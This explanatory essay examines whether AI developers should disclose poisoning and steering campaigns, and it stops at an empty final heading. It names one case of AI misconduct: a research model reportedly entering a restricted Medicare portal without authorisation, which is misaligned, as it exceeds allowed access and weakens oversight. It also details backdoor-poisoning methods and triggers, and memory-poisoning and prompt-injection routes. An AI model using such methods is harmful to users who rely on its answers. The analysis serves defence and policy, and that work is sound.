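# Should AI developers publicly disclose attempts to poison or steer their models?

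## What poisoning and steering campaigns are, and who could be told about them

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of what they can do from text that strangers wrote, including web pages. Many also read web pages while answering. Outsiders can therefore influence a model without breaking into anything, by publishing text and waiting for the model to pick it up. Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. "Steering campaign" is a broader term for an organised attempt by outsiders to bias a model's answers without users knowing, whether or not it touches training data. Advertisers, state propagandists, pranksters and opponents of AI have all tried one or the other.

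When a developer such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI detects a campaign, usually nobody outside the company can check. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies running commercial crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), including AI vendors, don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store. No general rule requires the developer to tell anyone about the campaign.

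### How a model gets its answers, and where outsiders can reach in

Developers build a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word fragment, or token, in an enormous body of text. Most of that text comes from crawls of the public web, which the developer filters for language, quality and duplicates. Anthropic notes that these crawls include personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that might end up in a training set. People without their own site can add text to comment sections, public code repositories and Wikipedia. In post-training, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example conversations and ratings, to turn it into a usable assistant. They mostly keep this data private, so an outsider would need some way to tamper with it, for instance through a contractor who supplies it.

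The most worrying result of poisoning is a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they search for documents and use them to write an answer. An outsider can influence these answers without affecting the model's training, and a page published in the morning may appear in an answer that afternoon. The easiest topics to exploit are those that reputable outlets have not covered, which the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) calls data voids. When asked about one, an assistant retrieves whatever pages exist, and someone may have created those pages to steer its answer. In a cruder example, AdNews' *Poison groups are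 ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that coordinated misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Some researchers use the term LLM grooming for publishing large amounts of web content so that language models will learn it in training or cite it through retrieval.

Attackers can also reach an assistant through an individual user, in two ways. Many assistants store facts and preferences about a user between conversations, and memory poisoning means inserting instructions or false facts into that store. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text the assistant reads, such as a hidden line in an email or a document. It can work because assistants have trouble separating text they should read from instructions they should follow. An attacker can use prompt injection to poison memory. A June post by Microsoft (2026)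 on guarding AI memory gives a hypothetical case in which a user opens a shared document with instructions hidden in its formatting. Nothing happens at first. Days later, when the user has little reason to think of the document, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant then writes the attacker's content into its memory, and the attacker receives every later update to the user's schedule.

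### Attempt, ingestion, effect

"Someone tried to poison our model" can refer to an attempt, ingestion or an effect. An attempt means that someone planted material. Ingestion means that the material entered the training data, the search index or the stored memory. An effect means that it changed the model's answers. An attempt doesn't always lead to ingestion, or ingestion to an effect.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, worked out how much gets lost along one route, comments on other people's web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training sets, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped their own text in for the real comments. Of these insertions, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained got through the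 filters of an openly published training pipeline. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

At that rate, someone who wanted 250 documents in the finished corpus would have to try posting to roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible only with a bot. The estimate covers a single pipeline. Graf and colleagues also simulated the posting to avoid harming live sites, so real anti-spam defences could make the success rate lower.

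Outsiders can know about some stages of a campaign and not others, as with Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers an endless supply of code and text with deliberate errors. Its makers announced it publicly. In January, Landymore (2026) wrote in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that it remained to be seen how many site owners would adopt it and whether AI companies could easily filter it out. By November, Zhang and colleagues could show that Common Crawl had stored 14 Poison Fountain documents in the first half of 2026, along with 495 from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. One Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a published training set. Filters may not help much, since 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Only the companies could find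 out whether any of this has changed a commercial model's answers.

### How much poison it takes

Earlier work on pretraining measured poison as a share of the training data, which implied that poisoning a large model would require a huge amount of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that this was wrong for one kind of attack. The study was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute.

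The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The team also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

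The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The backdoor worked almost equally well in the largest and smallest models, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control 0.1%, which would have meant planting 260 million tokens.

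This result has limits. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the post-training that normally turns a model into an assistant. In a side experiment with another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour. According to Anthropic's own summary, it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

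There was already some evidence that poisoning can survive post-training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data to test four attacks with different aims. Three measurably persisted through post-training. The fourth, meant to switch off the model's safety rules, did not persist as strongly.

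Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type commands into a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download a script from a certain address and run it when a file path containing the word "anthropic" came up. With poison at 0.1% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter agent. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

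But that 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a weaker trigger made of unusual characters, Hu and colleagues found that the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. So present evidence doesn't support applying the figure of 250 to attacks like this one.

Poison that aims at opinions seems to fade more easily. Graf and colleagues planted claims that one company was better than its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With poison at 0.1% of the data, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) rated the answer favouring the planted side as likelier in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After clean post-training, the gap shrank to under 3 points. Larger models generally kept less of the bias than smaller ones, the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found for their backdoor. Opinion poison may fade more easily because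 clean post-training changes how a model answers questions in general, but never contains a backdoor's trigger and so leaves the backdoor intact. All these models are tiny beside commercial ones, so neither trend reliably predicts what happens in commercial models.

### Three scenarios

A developer's position after finding a campaign depends a great deal on where the material went in.

In scenario A, companies hide instructions in links so that assistants will remember their brand. A visitor clicks a "Summarize with AI" button under a blog post. The link opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already typed in, which also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Weeks later, the visitor asks the assistant which supplier to use. Companies already do this. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies. These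 are ordinary businesses that anyone can look up, and a user who knows about the trick can delete the saved instruction in the assistant's settings.

In scenario B, AI answers cite a state-linked network of websites, as has happened with the pro-Russian Pravda network. It can be hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence were cited in 34.6% of the answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. Because the share did not rise before the vote, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues suggested that the gap came mainly from the way assistants retrieve pages. A developer in scenario B may therefore be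 looking at an influence operation, a fault in its own search tool in one language, or both. Not every citation is harmful, either. GDI accepts that an assistant can cite a hostile state's site if the answer identifies the source clearly and puts the claims in context.

In scenario C, a developer finds poisoned documents in the training data of a model that people are already using. The nearest public precedent concerns R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used for training, which allowed users to get past R1's safety rules. Pliny co-wrote an account of the episode, but an attacker with worse intentions would keep quiet. The developer would then have some suspicious documents and no assurance that it had found them all.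 Removing the poison might require retraining the model from scratch.

### The case for telling people, and the case against

The case for disclosure is that it tells people about attacks they may be unable to discover themselves. People who act on an assistant's answers cannot inspect its training data or search index, and in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, even a standard capability test did not reveal the backdoor. If the developer says nothing, the buyer in scenario A never checks the stored memories, and a bank that uses the model in scenario C never rechecks the code the model wrote. Other developers crawl the same web, so poison that one company finds may also be in its competitors' data. Anthropic gave a related reason for publishing the 250-document result, saying that defenders should not be "caught unaware of attacks they thought were impossible".

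But the people who ran the campaign will also read the disclosure. From a detailed account, they can learn which documents the developer caught and infer which it missed. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about models with open training data, where an attacker can study the published filters and adjust the text until it passes. Publicity can also help a failed campaign succeed by convincing people that their assistant repeats propaganda, even though the planted material never changed an answer. An accusation based on weak evidence could ruin an innocent business. And a company that searches hard for poisoned data and reports everything it finds will look less safe than a rival that never searches.

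### Who could be told

The benefits in the first argument and the risks in the second often come from telling different groups. A developer could tell at least six groups, which would use the information differently.

| Audience | What they could do | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Affected users and customers | Delete false memories, recheck decisions or code | Which product, which dates, which topics |
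| Owners of the sites or repositories that carry the material | Take it down, close the gap that let it in | The exact pages or files |
| Other developers | Search their own training data and indexes | Indicators: technical traces such as domains or text patterns |
| Government | Investigate who is behind it, warn agencies that use the model | Evidence about the actor |
| Independent researchers | Test the developer's claims, measure the effect | Samples, and some access to the model |
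| The public | Judge how far to trust AI answers and the companies behind them | That it happened, how large it was, whether it had an effect |

Only the last row requires public disclosure, which means publishing that a campaign took place, with or without its technical details. Restricted sharing means passing threat information to a closed group, such as other developers or an agency. Banerjee and Aarne want the US Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre for this. The owner of a code repository in scenario C is probably a bystander who would welcome a warning, but in scenarios A and B the site's owner may be running the campaign, and a notice would then reveal that it had been detected.

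Microsoft already handles disclosure about AI memory differently for different audiences. Its workplace assistant records each change to stored memory in a log that the customer's security staff can search. The company has also publicly credited outside researchers who reported memory attacks to it through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it.

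The developer chooses whom to tell, when, in how much detail and in what form. In scenario C, it could ask the code host to remove the planted files on the day it finds them and send text patterns to other developers the same week. It could warn customers once it knows which outputs to distrust, then publish an account months later that leaves out the trigger. It could also tell only the code host and other developers. The public would then never hear of the attack, though the company could fairly deny having kept silent. In scenario A, the developer gains little by waiting, because the links are already in plain view and users can repair the damage themselves.

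## Establishing whether a campaign happened and whether it worked

Before a developer can tell any of these groups about a campaign, it has to work out what it knows. A full report would cover the attempt, ingestion, the effect and who was behind the campaign, each of which needs its own evidence. For instance, a developer may see its model repeat a false story without knowing where the story came from.

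Researchers have studied the pro-Russian Pravda network more closely than any other suspected campaign, and they still disagree about most of this.

### What would count as evidence

Outsiders can gather much of the evidence that someone planted material on purpose. They can count a network's pages, estimate how many people read them, and check whether the sites suit crawlers better than human readers. A developer can add its crawl records, which list the pages its crawler fetched and when. These might show that a site gave the crawler different text from what a person sees in a browser.

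Outsiders find it harder to tell whether a model took in a campaign's material. For training data, the best evidence is the crawl records together with counts of the pages each cleaning step removed. For retrieval, it is the logs of what an assistant searched for, which pages came back and which it read. Normally only the developer has these records. Researchers often count the links in an answer instead, which can miss many of the sources a model used. When GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5, the model searched the web in two ways and only one produced citations, so GDI had to work out from the wording of the answers which sources the model had used.

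Outsiders can also test whether a model has memorised a text. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, describes such a test on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. The same test failed on a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab rightly concluded that archived pages don't necessarily reach a model. But the failed test doesn't show that Meta filtered these pages out, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. Meta's filter counts would show whether Meta removed them.

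Showing an effect requires comparing the same system with and without the material. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports such a test on Llama 2, an older Meta model. Researchers gave versions of the model extra pretraining on news scripted by a state, on other state-controlled news, or on CulturaX, a general collection of web text. They measured how often each version gave a more favourable answer than the original model, where 50% would mean no difference. CulturaX served as the control because any extra training changes a model a little. To show an effect, state news has to shift the answers further than ordinary text does.

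The comparison takes much less work with retrieval, because researchers can block the suspect sites and ask again. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the claim in question (10 and 13 of 34, too few to show a difference either way). An assistant may therefore give the same answer without the source it cited, so a citation doesn't prove that the source affected the answer.

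Developers can best identify who is behind a campaign when the culprits are their own customers. In August 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russian operation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the users hid their location to get around OpenAI's block on Russia, then generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described think tank based in Israel. OpenAI called the institute the "core" of the operation. It checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were real academic work credited to the wrong people.

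Someone who plants web pages for crawlers doesn't need an account with the developer, so the developer has roughly the same evidence as any outside investigator, such as domain registrations, hosting details and code shared across sites. A government agency may well have more.

### What is known about the Pravda network

VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified the network in February 2024. By spring 2025 it had about 150 domains aimed at 49 countries, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. The network only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6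 million articles a year. Few people read them, and one of the network's English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

The evidence about who runs the network is fairly good. VIGINUM traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and to the company's directors. This identifies an operator but does not establish who, if anyone, in the Russian government gives the orders.

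The evidence about the network's purpose is weaker. The American Sunlight Project suspected that the intended audience was AI because the network published an enormous amount and had almost no readers. DFRLab adds that the sites give crawlers a complete directory of their pages, which makes them easy to copy in bulk, though ordinary publishers do the same for search engines. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His talk shows that people in Russian propaganda circles had the idea, but NewsGuard offers no evidence that he runs the network. The network launched in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, so influencing chatbots can hardly have been its original purpose, though it may have become one since.

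Pravda's pages have entered retrieval, since several chatbots link to them. DFRLab also found about 40,000 pages from the English-language site in Common Crawl, a source of training data, by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is still a small share, as 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of a single monthly crawl, which holds roughly 2 billion items. DFRLab nonetheless expects the material to "almost certainly skew" future answers on Russian foreign policy. It could not test this prediction because the Llama model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda content existed.

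### What the audits measured

The best-known figure about the network is that chatbots repeat its claims a third of the time. It comes from NewsGuard, which asked 10 chatbots about 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread. NewsGuard asked about each story neutrally (the "innocent" prompt), as if it were true ("leading"), and in a way meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation ("malign"). Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

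Only 56 answers, or 12%, linked to a Pravda article carrying a false claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network may have influenced more answers. But because Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, a chatbot can repeat one without drawing on a Pravda page. NewsGuard itself warns that blocking the network would leave chatbots exposed to the original sources. The 33% therefore measures how often chatbots repeated stories that Pravda also carried, not how often Pravda changed an answer.

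Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested NewsGuard's interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), but just four of those used the citation to back up the claim.

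Several other audits looked for Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) checked four chatbots' answers for any source attributable to the Russian state. The audit was for ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. The British think tank Demos focused on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group set up by the founder of the Wagner mercenary force. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports the Demos results, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the number of answers. The largest audit is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), which used software built for the purpose to generate questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, and to score the answers.

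| Audit | Questions | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories, each asked in three ways | 450 from 10 chatbots | 33% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | 13 about Kremlin claims | 416 from 4 chatbots | 5% supported the claim, 8% cited Pravda |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 about the war in Ukraine, in five languages | 300 from 4 chatbots | 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state |
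| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group, in three languages | 3,000 from 5 models | 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as legitimate |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 from 2 models | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election, in three languages | 18,263 from 4 assistants | 34.6% of Russian, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers cited hostile-state sources |
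| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 from 5 models | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

### Why the results differ

Results that run from 5% to 71% look contradictory, but most of the gap comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted.

How often assistants cite pro-Russian sources depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In the ISD audit, 11% of neutral questions brought up sources tied to the Russian state, compared with 24% of questions that demanded material for a pro-Russian view. Alyukov and colleagues found no Pravda citations in 96 answers to three questions on widely debunked claims. They found 14 in 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in 160 answers to questions written to match obscure Pravda stories. GDI went furthest in this direction by asking only about topics that reputable outlets hadn't covered.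 Its 70% rate measures how an assistant behaves once a user has asked about such a data void, but not how often users do. Greene and Shapiro come closer to measuring that because they drew their questions from ordinary news, and their rate was even further below 10%.

Auditors also disagree about what it means to repeat a claim. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it passed on the story "only with a caveat urging caution". In an earlier NewsGuard audit, 152 of 570 answers contained the false story outright and 29 more repeated it with a disclaimer, according to BHRRC's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. The rate is 27% without the disclaimed answers and 32% with them. The difference is far larger in GDI's data. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of answers but presented it as true in only 28% of those, or about 20% of all its answers.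 The same calculation gives about 34% for Mistral. Someone could therefore use the same test to cite either an alarming 70% or a reassuring 20% for Claude.

Counting citations can overstate a campaign's influence, since an assistant may link to a propaganda site while debunking it. The Latvian answers were generally factual even when they cited hostile-state sources. A separate failing was that they rarely included the fact that a state was behind the source.

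Results can also depend on the language of the questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked only in English, and the ISD audit found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Neither tested Russian, the language in which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found by far the highest rate in Latvia. They also ran a comparison during the Swedish election, where 20.9% of the Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. An audit limited to Western European languages would miss these Russian-language results.

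Chance also affects an assistant's answers. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), the preprint behind Greene and Shapiro's audit, criticises earlier work for ignoring this uncertainty, asking few questions and not explaining how the auditors chose them. So their large audit is the best guide to how often people who ask about Ukraine get propaganda in reply. It provides little evidence about Russian speakers in Latvia, and like the other audits it can't show why an assistant picked a source.

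### Manipulation or missing coverage

Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the Pravda citations better than LLM grooming does. If grooming had worked, they reason, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of topics, but they did so only on obscure ones. They also argue that the network's operators are not deliberately targeting voids, because the operators translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, rather than concentrating on obscure topics.

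The first half of this argument is stronger against grooming through training data than against grooming through retrieval. A campaign aimed at retrieval should do best where few other sources cover a topic, so a successful campaign would also produce citations that cluster on obscure topics. The second half is reasonable but not decisive, because automated translation is cheap and an operator who can afford to publish everything doesn't need to pick targets.

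The two explanations also overlap, because inventing an event creates both a false story and the data void it fills. Mainstream outlets had not covered Russia's supposed capture of Volnoye because, according to GDI, it had not happened.

Results from Latvia fit neither explanation well. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations to hostile-state sources there, and openly state-run media and institutions made up most of the rest. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should not exist. This may be because state media are easier for assistants to access. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American think tank, points out that leading newspapers in democratic countries usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Qatar and Turkey are free to read. An assistant can therefore have almost no sources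 to draw on for a topic that newspapers have covered thoroughly.

Developers have done little to clear this up. According to BHRRC's page, AI companies did not respond to the earlier NewsGuard audit. When Euronews contacted five companies about the Demos results, xAI and Google had not replied by the time of publication. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a since-retired model that was available only to software developers and not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. Both objections are fair, because a finished assistant may search and filter differently, but neither company's reported reply included a figure for the product people use. A source familiar with Anthropic described a team that detects foreign influence operations, but also gave no numbers. In its fuller reply, OpenAI added that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public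 sources and cites them openly. Users can see from citations what one answer relied on, but researchers can't use them to determine how often an assistant reads Pravda pages or what else it could have read.

The auditors have not been entirely open either. NewsGuard withheld the results for individual chatbots, saying the problem was systemic, and Alyukov and colleagues complain that it didn't publish its full list of questions or its scoring rules. A developer would therefore have struggled to contest its share of the 33%.

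Retrieval logs could settle part of the dispute. Suppose that an assistant has cited Pravda, and the developer looks up what its search returned:

- If the search found no reliable page on the topic, the cause was a data void.
- If it found reliable pages that the assistant could not open, the cause was a paywall or a block on crawlers.
- If it found reliable pages that the assistant could open, and the assistant used Pravda anyway, then either the ranking is at fault or the network has learned to exploit it.

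The developer could then remove the network's pages and rerun the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. It could also count how often real users ask questions that lead to these pages, which outside auditors cannot do. Alyukov and colleagues ask AI companies for aggregated data of this kind, and Maristany de las Casas writes that without better access nobody can assess whether large-scale grooming is happening.

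But the logs would not show why someone published a page, because they record what the assistant did. The same entry would appear whether TigerWeb wanted to influence AI, attract search traffic or impress whoever was paying it. The logs would also contain nothing about training data. And a developer that blames bad answers on missing coverage is clearing its own search tool, so outsiders would want to check a sample of the logs themselves.

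### Scenario C in numbers

In scenario C, where the poison is in the training data of a model already in use, the developer has to reason from counts. The following numbers are illustrative. The developer discovers that its crawler fetched 40,000 planted pages, about as many as DFRLab found from Pravda in Common Crawl. Its filters removed 99% of them before training:

40,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 400 pages left

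In the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor, however much clean text surrounded them. The success of an attack of that kind depends on how many pages get past the filters, rather than the percentage removed. If a campaign published 40,000 pages, filters that removed 99% would let through 400. Reporting the 99% figure would be truthful and would sound like a narrow escape, but the filters would have had to remove more than 99.375% to leave fewer than 250 pages. A percentage also hides the size of the attempt. The same 99% filter would let through 36,000 pages from a network that publishes 3.6 million a year.

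Measuring the pages as a share of the training data can mislead in the same way. If each page has 1,000 tokens and the model trained on 10 trillion, the planted text makes up 0.000004% of the total. A share that small would offer little reassurance if the pages contained a backdoor, but more if they only pushed an opinion. Graf and colleagues tested opinion bias with a share 25,000 times larger, and most of the bias disappeared after clean post-training.

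Still, finding 400 pages doesn't prove that they affected the model. The 250 documents in the experiment all taught the same response to the same trigger, while propaganda pages are much more varied. NewsGuard counted 207 false claims on the Pravda network, so 400 pages spread evenly across them would come to about two per claim, competing with any accurate text on the same subjects in the training data. The developer would have far more reason to worry if all 400 contained the same odd phrase followed by the same command. It should therefore check what the pages have in common before concluding anything from their number.

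The figure of 400 also includes only the pages the developer recognised. If the network had another 10,000 pages on domains that nobody has linked to it, and the general quality filters removed 95% of those, 500 more would remain in the training data uncounted.

The developer could look for an effect by training two sets of small models on the same data, with the 400 pages included for only one set. It would then ask both sets about the planted claims, and about similar claims that nobody planted, to see whether any difference is specific to the campaign. Finding no effect would be useful, but it would not show that the commercial model, which is far larger, was unaffected. An honest report would give the number of pages found, the number that reached training and the tests the developer ran. If the tests found no effect, the developer could defend saying that it found none on these questions,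 but not that the attack had none.

### What it costs to report too early

A developer that names a culprit too soon may accuse the wrong people. The Burke Institute disputed OpenAI's account of it, even though that account rested on the company's own user records. The institute said that it was a legitimate think tank and that outsiders who cite its work are not thereby working with it. Reporters could check some of OpenAI's evidence themselves, and a professor whom the institute's website listed as an expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that she had no connection with it. The institute's argument would be stronger in a case of planted web pages, because anyone can republish an article from RT without taking orders from Moscow. Someone could also plant pages that promote a competitor in order to get that competitor accused.

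Exaggerating a campaign's effect does a different kind of damage. NewsGuard wrote that its audit was "validating" Dougan's promise of a new channel for Kremlin propaganda, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* brought the one-third figure to a wide audience. By November 2025, amid similar warnings about elections in Australia and Japan, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) was asking whether Russia had really groomed AI or the public was "in the middle of a moral panic". Alyukov and colleagues note that the operators of Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets, so an inflated report from a Western company could help them get paid. They also cite research suggesting that alarm about disinformation makes people more sceptical of reliable news and more willing to support repressive policies.

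Misidentifying the cause also leads to the wrong fix. A developer that blamed Pravda for what happened in Latvia might block all the network's domains and announce that it had dealt with the problem, even though about 99% of the citations to hostile-state sources would remain.

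## Why developers stay silent, and when they choose to speak

A developer with solid evidence of a campaign must still decide whether to publish it. Much of the benefit would go to others, such as users and rival developers, while most of the downsides would fall on the developer. Companies that suffer data breaches have faced a similar choice for two decades, and economists have measured some of the consequences. The consequences for AI developers are hard to measure because few poisoning cases are public.

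### Reasons to stay silent

A developer may fear that disclosure will drive customers away. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested whether customers left Home Depot, a US chain of home improvement stores, after criminals stole 56 million card numbers from it in 2014. A journalist broke the news before the company announced anything. The researchers had 20 weeks of debit card sales from 302 stores, covering the weeks before and after. The breach affected every store, so they compared stores by how easily angry customers could go elsewhere: 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, and 114 did not.

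The stores near a Lowe's showed no detectable loss of sales or visits. The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of 10% or even 15%, but the visit counts make a drop of much more than 5% unlikely.

This is only partly reassuring for an AI developer, because poison can damage the product itself, while stolen card numbers don't affect the goods a store sells. Chatbot users can also switch to a competitor in seconds. Hydari and colleagues cite an earlier study of a retailer with several sales channels, where customers spent less through the breached channel and moved to an unaffected one, though the effect faded with time. The fear of losing customers is most reasonable in scenario C, where the developer can't promise that its model is clean, and less reasonable in scenario A, where users can delete the planted memory themselves.

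Legal liability is a stronger reason for silence. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) write in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* that lawsuits follow almost every data breach, whether the company announces it or someone else discovers it. A company that says nothing avoids the lawsuit unless it gets caught. A person harmed by a poisoned model could learn from a public report that the model had a fault and when the developer found out, both of which are otherwise hard to establish. But if the attack came to light anyway, that date would count against a developer that had kept quiet and gone on selling the model.

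Developers also have reasons to keep their training data secret. One is that authors and publishers have sued several of them over the works in it. A poisoning report could weaken a developer's position in such a case even if it mentioned none of those works. If the developer can find 400 planted pages and name the sites they came from, a court may ask why it can't do the same for a novelist's books. This worry doesn't apply to prompts hidden in links or to pages an assistant retrieves, since neither involves training data. Even in scenario C, the developer could publish the number of planted pages and the dates without describing the rest of its data.

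A disclosure can also help competitors. Their salespeople can quote it to customers, and their engineers can use it to clean their own data without paying for the investigation. But competitors can help the developer too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when the company investigated other labs for copying its model Claude, industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed some of its findings.

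Some developers may worry that a report will bring an investigation or new rules. OpenAI's experience in Australia suggests that waiting can increase that risk. On 18 June 2026, one of its research models entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal without authorisation. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached any patient's records, so the direct harm may have been small. But Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts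 that revealed delays and worries in Canberra, so the government may have been slow too. OpenAI's own model caused this incident, which gave Albanese more reason to be angry than an outside attack would have. But a government that had relied on a poisoned model for three months would probably also complain about the delay.

The best reason for silence is uncertainty about the facts, because a premature report can accuse the wrong people or exaggerate a campaign's effect. Uncertainty can justify a delay or careful wording, but it rarely justifies permanent silence, since a developer can publish what it knows and say what remains unclear. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts that "likely originated" in China and acknowledged that it could not establish exactly which institution some of the operators belonged to.

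### Reasons to speak

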